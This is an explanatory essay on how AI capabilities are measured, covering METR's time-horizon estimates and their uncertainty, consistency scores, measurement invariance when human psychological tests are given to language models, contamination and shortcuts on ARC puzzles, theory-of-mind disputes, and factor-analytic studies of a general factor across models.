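The equation ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t relates a model's chance of success on a task, p, to the time the task takes a human, t. α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if t is in minutes, α is 4.79 and β is 0.693, the horizon is 2^6.91, or about 120 minutes. With this β, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

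| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% figure to decide how much work to give an agent without checking its output.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even when it averages 50%. METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.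 A model may therefore be much more dependable than its horizon suggests for users who know which tasks it can do. Users who don't know this gain little by asking it to try again.

A horizon also doesn't show whether the model is better than people. The human time comes from the professionals who completed the task, and some failed. A model with a two-hour horizon could complete two-hour tasks more often than the people METR hired, or less often.

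### How precise the estimates are

The uncertainty is large and has grown as models have improved. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that estimate literally. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks are more often guesses, and the best models already solve most of the suite.

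None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, which comes from extending the fitted curve, is more than twice as long as any task the model attempted. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that this suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Estimates for older models have changed too. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to the larger suite and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though most of the new figures were within the old confidence intervals. Correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). METR thinks the selection of tasks matters more, often making an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

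METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped this assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals became 14% wider. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed had a larger effect, raising the horizons by 28 to 47%. For example, if one person finishes in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records a two-hour task, although most people would probably take longer. On the other hand, METR's times may be too long because the people it hires are new to each task, and METR says that professionals doing similar work in their own jobs would probably be faster.

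The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every human time were 30% too short, every horizon would be too short by the same proportion, without changing the doubling time. A percentage error that grew with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short and lead METR to underestimate how quickly models are improving.

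### What an hour of difficulty means

The newsletter Understanding AI compared GPT-2, which could do tasks that take people about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks that take people around three hours. Three hours is 5,400 times as long as two seconds, so the newsletter suggested that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder". This assumes that a task that takes people twice as long is twice as hard.

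Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, then compared this with the time people took. Longer tasks were generally harder, but between 2 and 30 minutes the difficulty hardly changed. A system that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to get from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's curve cannot represent such a flat stretch, because it assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount.

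Despite this problem, METR's chart still seems to track how capable the systems are, though its labels in hours are less reliable, especially for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's. They add that nobody can assume the pattern will continue for tasks longer than those in the suite.

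Other critics object to the kind of task used. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the longer tasks were cybersecurity competitions and machine-learning problems, which AI companies specifically train their models to do. It counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The larger suite came after this critique but covers the same three fields, so the objection about training still applies.

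METR accepts that its horizons apply only to these fields. It reports similar exponential growth in others, though at very different levels, and expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method hardly works, because longer tasks aren't consistently harder for a model, so no task length clearly separates the tasks it can do from those it can't. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was a poor guide to AI success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

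In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured the extrapolated horizons, which come from converting models' scores on a different index into METR's hours, so the conversion could account for some of the gap.

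Some of the gap could also come from whose time is measured. METR says that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need only 20 minutes, which alone would produce a sixfold gap between METR's scale and a company's. METR also gives models well-specified tasks with automatic scoring, and it found that they did worse on messier tasks and much worse when it scored the work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. Naam's figures are therefore weak evidence that METR measured its tasks incorrectly, but they are a good reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of office work.

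In November 2026 METR responded to some of these problems with new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and their title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new tasks include much longer ones and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

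AI models are also improving at tasks without a clear check for success. On evaluation design, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But these are expert ratings, and nobody can convert them into hours of human work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Consistency

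METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised cares a great deal about whether it gets easy tasks right every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested AI models on 544 prompts that the researchers considered easy for people. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions. The strictest score, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly.

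The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Under the strict rule, they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop follows from simple arithmetic. If a test-taker has the same chance of answering each prompt correctly and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all four right is the single-prompt chance to the fourth power.

| Chance of getting one prompt right | Chance of getting at least one of four right | Chance of getting all four right |
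|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% |

A model that gets 97% of prompts right would therefore be expected to score about 89% by the strict rule, close to what the best models achieved. The strict score still adds information because it also depends on how the mistakes are spread across families. A model that failed every prompt in 3% of the families and none elsewhere would have scored 97% by both rules. The lower strict scores mean that the mistakes were spread over many families. All five models succeeded at least once in every family, so they seem to have had the necessary abilities but used them unreliably.

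Across the 18 models tested, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text.

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that would expose such failures. They kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. This selection lowers the scores, as it does for Humanity's Last Exam, so 85.8% does not estimate how reliably models handle easy tasks in general.

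The headline results are also not evidence that models are less reliable than people, because they apply the strict rule only to models. For people, Kelly and colleagues require only that a majority can complete the tasks. A prompt that 60% of people answer correctly would meet that condition, but someone with a 60% chance on each of four prompts would get all four right only 13% of the time. Kelly and colleagues do compare models' errors with what people find difficult, but that comparison doesn't measure how often the same person gets a whole family right. People miscount mugs too, especially when tired or in a hurry. To average 95% by the strict rule, they would have to get almost 99% of individual prompts right.

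## Whether a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person

When a language model takes a test that psychologists designed for people, its score may be an accurate count of its right answers, but it doesn't necessarily measure what the same score measures in a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the example of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to assume that a test score means the same thing for a model as for a person, because the score may describe a trait that the model doesn't have.

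This problem arises at the fifth step in going from a task result to a claim about intelligence, which is to infer an ability from a score. That inference can fail even if the tasks are well chosen, the human sample is representative and the conditions are fair.

### How psychologists build a test

Sühr and colleagues use a personality test to illustrate how psychologists develop tests. Psychologists start with the behaviour they want to explain, such as how much people worry or seek company. They propose a few traits that might explain it and write items that people with more or less of each trait should answer differently. Then they try the items on a sample of the people the test is for, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together, to check whether the items group by trait as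 planned. They replace items that don't fit and check the rest against answers they had set aside, to avoid keeping items that worked only by chance.

Test developers use human answers at every stage of building a test. They keep an item because it separates people who have more of a trait from people who have less, but the item may not do this in any other group. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, is for older adolescents, so nobody would use it to assess a young child, even one who could fill in the answer sheet.

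A language model differs from the people in the sample much more than a child does. The items might relate to the trait differently in a model than in a person, in which case researchers could try to write better ones. Or the trait might not exist in models at all, and then no choice of items would help.

### IQ scores for machines

Scores on intelligence tests also get their meaning from comparison with other people. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), the first standardised intelligence test, by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, gave children a "mental age", and IQ began as the ratio of mental age to actual age. A six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old would have an IQ of 150 (9/6 × 100). Modern tests compare people with others of about the same age. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so someone with an IQ of 130 did better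 than about 98% of their age group.

Chatbots have done well on puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, and on recent versions of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. A tester can convert a chatbot's results into an IQ using the table for 30-year-olds, but a chatbot doesn't belong to any human age group, and the table for 70-year-olds could give a different IQ for the same answers.

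One of the Wechsler tasks is to repeat a list of digits. Most adults can repeat about seven, and the number gives some indication of their working memory, which they also need for mental arithmetic and for following a complicated argument. A language model can copy the digits from its prompt, so it could repeat a list of several hundred. That would be far above human level, but it wouldn't be good evidence that the model could follow a complicated argument.

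### Measurement invariance

Sühr and colleagues describe the relationship between an item score and an ability with a simple equation:

score = α + λ × ability + ε

The intercept, α, is the score expected from someone with an ability of zero. The loading, λ, is how much the score rises with each extra unit of ability. The noise, ε, covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck.

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

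F(X | ability = y, group = g) = F(X | ability = y)

where F is the distribution of the score X. This means that if a tester already knew a test-taker's ability, finding out whether the test-taker was a person or a machine would not change the score the tester expected.

Suppose that people's scores follow 10 + 5 × ability and models' scores follow 30 + 1 × ability, leaving out the noise.

| Score | Ability of a person with this score | Ability of a model with this score |
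|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 0 |
| 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 6 | 10 |

When a person and a model both score 30, the person has an ability of 4 and the model has none. The model's high intercept might come from memorised answers, which earn marks without any ability. The comparison can also understate the model's ability. When both score 40, the model has more ability than the person, but its low loading means the extra ability adds few marks.

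Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they check for invariance by estimating the intercepts and loadings separately for each group and comparing them. If only the loadings match, a ten-point gain means the same improvement in both groups, but equal scores don't mean equal ability.

### Evidence from personality and ability tests

Sühr and colleagues carried out part of this check on a personality item that asks people whether they are someone who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Psychologists use the item to measure open-mindedness, and its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people. The researchers gave GPT-4 the 60-item questionnaire 100 times, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and analysed the runs as if they were 100 people. For GPT-4, the item's loading was only 0.25. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the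 trait explains, which was 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 100 runs of one model aren't much like 470 different people. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the items, so the researchers had to leave them out. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, their open-mindedness would hardly change, so it couldn't explain much of the variation in their answers, even if the item measured it well. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they also found no invariance when they made the answers vary in other ways, such as by giving the model different personas.

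*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing 56 different models with 20,993 people. Its personality questionnaire includes opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agreed more with the anxious statements tended to agree less with the calm ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Among models the correlation was +0.68, so those that agreed more with the anxious statements also tended to agree more with the calm ones.

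The likely explanation is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the question. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything would seem anxious if all the statements were about worrying, but it would score exactly in the middle if half were about staying calm. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Most of the models were fairly small, but the ten commercial ones also had more bias than the average person.

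These are good reasons not to use a human questionnaire to describe a model's personality. They are weaker evidence about intelligence tests, because these have right answers and a model that agreed with every statement would score poorly.

Some evidence suggests that ability tests can also lack invariance, even when all the test-takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English and translated versions of MMLU and of MGSM, a set of mathematics problems. After allowing for how well models did overall in each language, about 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items were significantly easier or harder in translation than in English. The average change across both benchmarks was about 22 percentage points, enough to turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into 28% or 72%. Poor translations may partly explain this. But if translating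 an item can change its difficulty this much, testers shouldn't assume that an item works the same way for a model as for a person.

### Contamination and shortcuts

Contamination can earn a model marks for answers it has already seen, so ARC Prize scores models on unpublished puzzles. However, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had almost certainly seen many other ARC puzzles during training, which is a subtler problem. ARC Prize (2025) found signs of this when it tested the model. People see ARC puzzles as coloured grids, but models receive grids of digits from 0 to 9, and the instructions didn't mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, Deep Think still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the correct colours. Even if it had guessed that the digits stood for ten colours, it would have had only a 1 in 90 chance of matching both correctly.

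ARC Prize believes this familiarity helps models, but it doesn't know how much, or whether developers trained on the puzzles deliberately. Knowing the colours isn't much of an advantage in itself, since people can see them. It matters more that the model had probably practised on many similar puzzles, because the test was supposed to measure how it handled new ones. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't solve this if they closely resemble the public ones.

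A model's familiarity with some tasks can also lead it to misread new ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models repeatedly mistook new games for known ones, such as Tetris and Sokoban.

Even without contamination, a model may find a shortcut, a pattern that leads to the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. Her group asked people and three models to solve simplified ARC puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When they solved a puzzle, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%.

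In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, OpenAI's o3 used a rule that didn't fit the examples and got the right answer by luck. Gemini found a rule that fit the examples but gave the wrong answer. Its rule was based on the numerical properties of the digits that stood for colours, so a person looking at coloured squares could not have made the same mistake.

Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When Mitchell's group used pictures instead of digits, the models solved few of the puzzles. But their output sometimes included the right rule, which they failed to apply because of another error, such as getting the size of the grid wrong.

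A model's score can also depend on wording that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes on tasks whose correct answer was an uncommon piece of text than on equivalent tasks whose answer was more common.

### The theory-of-mind dispute

Researchers have argued over all these explanations when debating whether language models have a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. A common test for children uses a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to separate what Sally believes from where the marble really is. Children can usually do this from around age four.

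In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories of this kind to several language models and concluded that the best, GPT-3.5, did as well as nine-year-olds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a later version of the study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

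Kosinski thought that this forced psychologists either to accept that the tests are valid and language models have a theory of mind, or to reconsider the tests they have been using on children. Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that a test can be valid for people and still be misleading for machines. Such a test may lack measurement invariance.

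Ullman supported this by making small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one of the originals, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the word that completes a sentence about what she believes. But it hardly changed its answer when Sam had good reason not to believe the label.

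| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had just moved the cat, would think it was still in the basket.

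Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers instead of learning to multiply.

The results were also sensitive to trivial details. When Ullman asked what Sam loved eating, instead of what she believed was in the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn. He had originally reported that it favoured chocolate, because an extra space before one sentence in his prompt made that answer likelier.

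Two years later, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) pointed out problems with altered stories as well. An experiment by James Strachan and colleagues had shown that people also do worse on them, although the models did worse still. A longer story gives the reader more to keep track of, and someone who didn't understand "transparent" could fail despite having no trouble reasoning about beliefs. Extra details can also suggest the wrong answer. If a story says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned this and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

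Later success on the same stories might not mean much either. Hu and colleagues warn about "training away", where developers train a model on published examples of its failures. The model then gets those examples right but may be no better at similar ones.

To reduce this risk, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude passed most of them, which suggests that they were less easily misled than GPT-3.5. But nearly all of them failed on two types of story in which a character returns to a room and should be able to see where an object has gone, because the containers are transparent or the object is on top of one. In one of these stories, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude described this as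 "a classic false belief task" and predicted that the owner would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude's reasoning also fits a simpler explanation, that the model recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the usual answer. The researchers gave these stories only to models, so it is hard to judge how serious the failure is, since some people might have made the same mistake.

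Other researchers have replaced stories with games in which players must act on their predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5 play a version of rock-paper-scissors against three increasingly sophisticated computer opponents. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent and did better than people. However, people had only three seconds for each move, while GPT-5 could reason before choosing.

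In a second game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did much worse, with an average payoff of 18.5. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average rose to 27.8, about the human level. GPT-4.1 therefore had more of the relevant ability than its original score suggested.

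*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes some evidence from inside the models. In one experiment, two small models processed a false-belief story, and researchers could use the models' internal activity to identify separately what the character believed and what was really true. A model that had only learned to repeat a standard answer would not need to represent these separately.

But small changes in wording still matter, at least in the small open models that Rivière and Jones followed through training in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026). Verbs such as "thinks" made the models more likely to expect the character to hold a false belief, even when the belief was true.

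### Methods from research on infants and animals

Psychologists who study infants and animals can't ask them to explain their answers, so they need other ways to tell an ability from a trick. Mitchell argues that AI researchers should use the same methods. Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real, partly because he could answer when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed.

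Asking Hans harder sums would not have revealed this, because he would have got those right too. Pfungst found it by thinking of another way the horse could have been getting the answers, then creating conditions in which that method would fail.

Infant research shows how long it can take to work out what a test measures. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and almost all of them then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When the climber bounced in both kinds of scene, infants chose the two puppets equally often. J. K. Hamlin, one of the original researchers, replied in 2015 that changes to the puppet show might have stopped infants from understanding what the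 climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis used controlled variations to examine a claim that GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on tests of analogy. In one kind of problem, "abc" changes to "abd", and the test-taker has to change "pqrs" in the same way, to "pqrt". Lewis and Mitchell invented alphabets with the letters in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. A system that understood "the next letter" should be able to use any alphabet, so the models' original scores probably depended in part on knowing the usual one.

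More recent models have passed some tests of this kind. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) used a text-based game that drew on experiments with infants and primates. Characters see objects moving between containers but miss some of the moves when they leave the room. One character then has to name what is in a container, and a right answer earns a point for that character's team. The player can tell someone the answer or ask for it, either of which deducts half a point, or do nothing, with no deduction. The best choice depends on who knows what and on whether the character who has to answer is a teammate or an opponent.

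Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When the models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer ones matched people at judging what others knew. To check whether they were really keeping track of this, Ackerman changed the stories. Adding irrelevant events made little consistent difference to the models' accuracy, but adding more changes in what the characters knew lowered it. This suggests that the models were following each character's knowledge, since confusion from longer stories would not easily explain the difference.

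However, none of the models did much better than chance at recognising when they themselves lacked information, unless they could write out their reasoning first. The ten people did about equally well at judging what others knew and at noticing their own ignorance. If a person does well at the first, we can reasonably expect them to do well at the second, but we can't expect this of a model that gets the same score without writing out its reasoning. When they could reason in writing, the best models did almost perfectly on every part of the game.

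In some ways these methods suit AI better than animals. Pfungst couldn't erase Hans's memory between trials, but a researcher can test a model on thousands of variations, starting afresh each time. Sühr and colleagues add that researchers can change a model's training data and see whether its scores change as a theory predicts. But each control experiment rules out only some of the possible explanations. The dispute about infants lasted 17 years, whereas companies replace their models within months, and developers can train new ones on any published test.

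### What a test can show without invariance

One reply to Sühr and colleagues is that human tests have shortcuts too. Students memorise past papers, and even the people in Mitchell's study sometimes solved a puzzle without stating the intended rule. This is a good reason not to demand a perfect test for machines. But psychologists have had decades to find the tricks people use and write items that defeat them, and they have much less experience with the tricks models use. A model can also memorise far more text than a person can, so an exam that is hard for people to pass by memory alone might be easy for a model to pass that way.

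A stronger reply is that a test can be useful without invariance. In the earlier example, models' scores followed 30 + 1 × ability, so a higher score still meant a better model. A company could record how well its past models did on a test and at a particular job, then use a new model's score to predict its performance at that job. It would not need to know whether the test measures the same ability in people. But the low loading would make the predictions less precise. If luck changes a score by five points, the estimated ability changes by one unit for a person and by five units for a model.

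Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can be useful for ranking models. When researchers made new versions of two image benchmarks, including ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data, which rules out most comparisons between different companies' models, as well as comparisons with people.

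A tester can't assume that a score predicts the same things about a model as about a person. A law graduate who passes the bar exam is unlikely to invent court cases, but a language model might pass and still invent them. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that AI had generated. Testers have to check the cases a model cites to find out whether it invents them.

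The last reply is that a machine could be intelligent even if it works very differently from a person. Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same computations, and think tests of theory of mind should look at the computations. They imagine an engineer who hears that children show they recognise themselves in a mirror by touching a red dot on their own forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, so the robot passes the test without recognising itself.

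The robot's trick is a problem because it works only on this test, not because the robot differs from a child. A pocket calculator also multiplies differently from people, but it can multiply numbers it has never been given, so there is no reason to deny that it multiplies. Requiring a machine to compute as people do would repeat the chauvinism that Block warned against in his Martian example. A lack of invariance therefore shows that a machine's score can't be read on the human scale, but not that the machine is unintelligent.

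Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, based on traits that distinguish one model from another. Calibrating such a test as psychologists do would require a representative sample of models, but nobody has agreed on what counts as representative. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of the same few, so treating them all as separate individuals would be like calibrating a human test on a few very large families.

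## Whether many task scores add up to general intelligence

Even if every test measured the same ability in a machine as in a person, someone would still have to combine the scores before calling the machine generally intelligent. Suppose one system gets full marks in six of ten equally weighted domains and zero in the other four, while another gets 60% in all ten. Both average 60%, but whether they are equally intelligent depends on what "general" means. Psychologists use the word more precisely than most AI researchers do.

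### The general factor in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, explained it. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

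Psychologists study such patterns with factor analysis, which works roughly as follows.

1. Give many different tests to many test-takers.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the factor, an unobserved quantity, that would best account for these correlations. Each test's loading shows how closely its scores follow the factor.
4. Check whether the tests still correlate once the factor is taken into account. If they do, add another factor, and stop when a further one would explain too little to be worth including.
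5. Look at which tests have the highest loadings on each factor and decide what to call it.

Suppose a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on a factor and a jigsaw test loads 0.6. If the tests have nothing else in common, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores and 36% of the variation in jigsaw scores, an average of 50%. In real batteries of human tests, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

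Factor analysis can't show what causes the correlations. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, but Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlap between tests would produce the same pattern. If two tests each draw on 100 small, unrelated skills and have 50 of them in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5 without any general ability. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* therefore separates "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single capacity that would explain it. Psychologists still disagree about whether that capacity exists, though hardly anyone disputes the pattern.

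The pattern also doesn't show how able the test-takers are. Ilić and Gignac note that people show a general factor at every level of ability. A group of very weak AI models could show one too, so finding one would not mean the models had reached human level.

### The same method applied to language models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, so scores on different tests were more strongly related than they are in people.

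Part of the reason is that the tests were more reliable, since the typical test had about 300 items and models don't get tired. The tests were also more alike than those in a human battery, because they all used text. But these explanations don't seem to be enough. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was still 0.63, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 among the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence test.

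In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had earlier analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They called these comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and together the three accounted for 82% of the variation. The language-modelling factor came mostly from tests of next-token prediction, which Ilić and Gignac did not include. With so few models, the three factors fitted the data rather poorly, though the researchers also ran a second analysis that works better with small samples.

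A general factor and three narrower ones can exist together. Psychologists often describe human abilities with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The three factors among language models correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could sit above them.

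Newer studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found one that accounted for 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

### Ability, or size and training

Models differ from one another in ways that people don't. Some have a thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as others, and newer models are usually better at nearly everything. These differences can strongly affect the results.

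| Model | Year | Coding score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at law. Yet across all four models, the correlation between coding and law scores is 0.92, and a single dimension accounts for 96% of the variation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that its own data has the same problem, because models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

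Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting the score expected from each model's release date. The dominant dimension still accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%, so the passage of time explains only some of the pattern.

Model size also explains some of the correlation between task scores. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns allowed for the number of parameters, the average correlation across 19 reasoning and language tasks fell substantially, from 0.64 to 0.48, but most of it remained.

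Kearns's other evidence is weaker. A standard factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. Kearns's next model, which included size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But the same model without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the S-shaped curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

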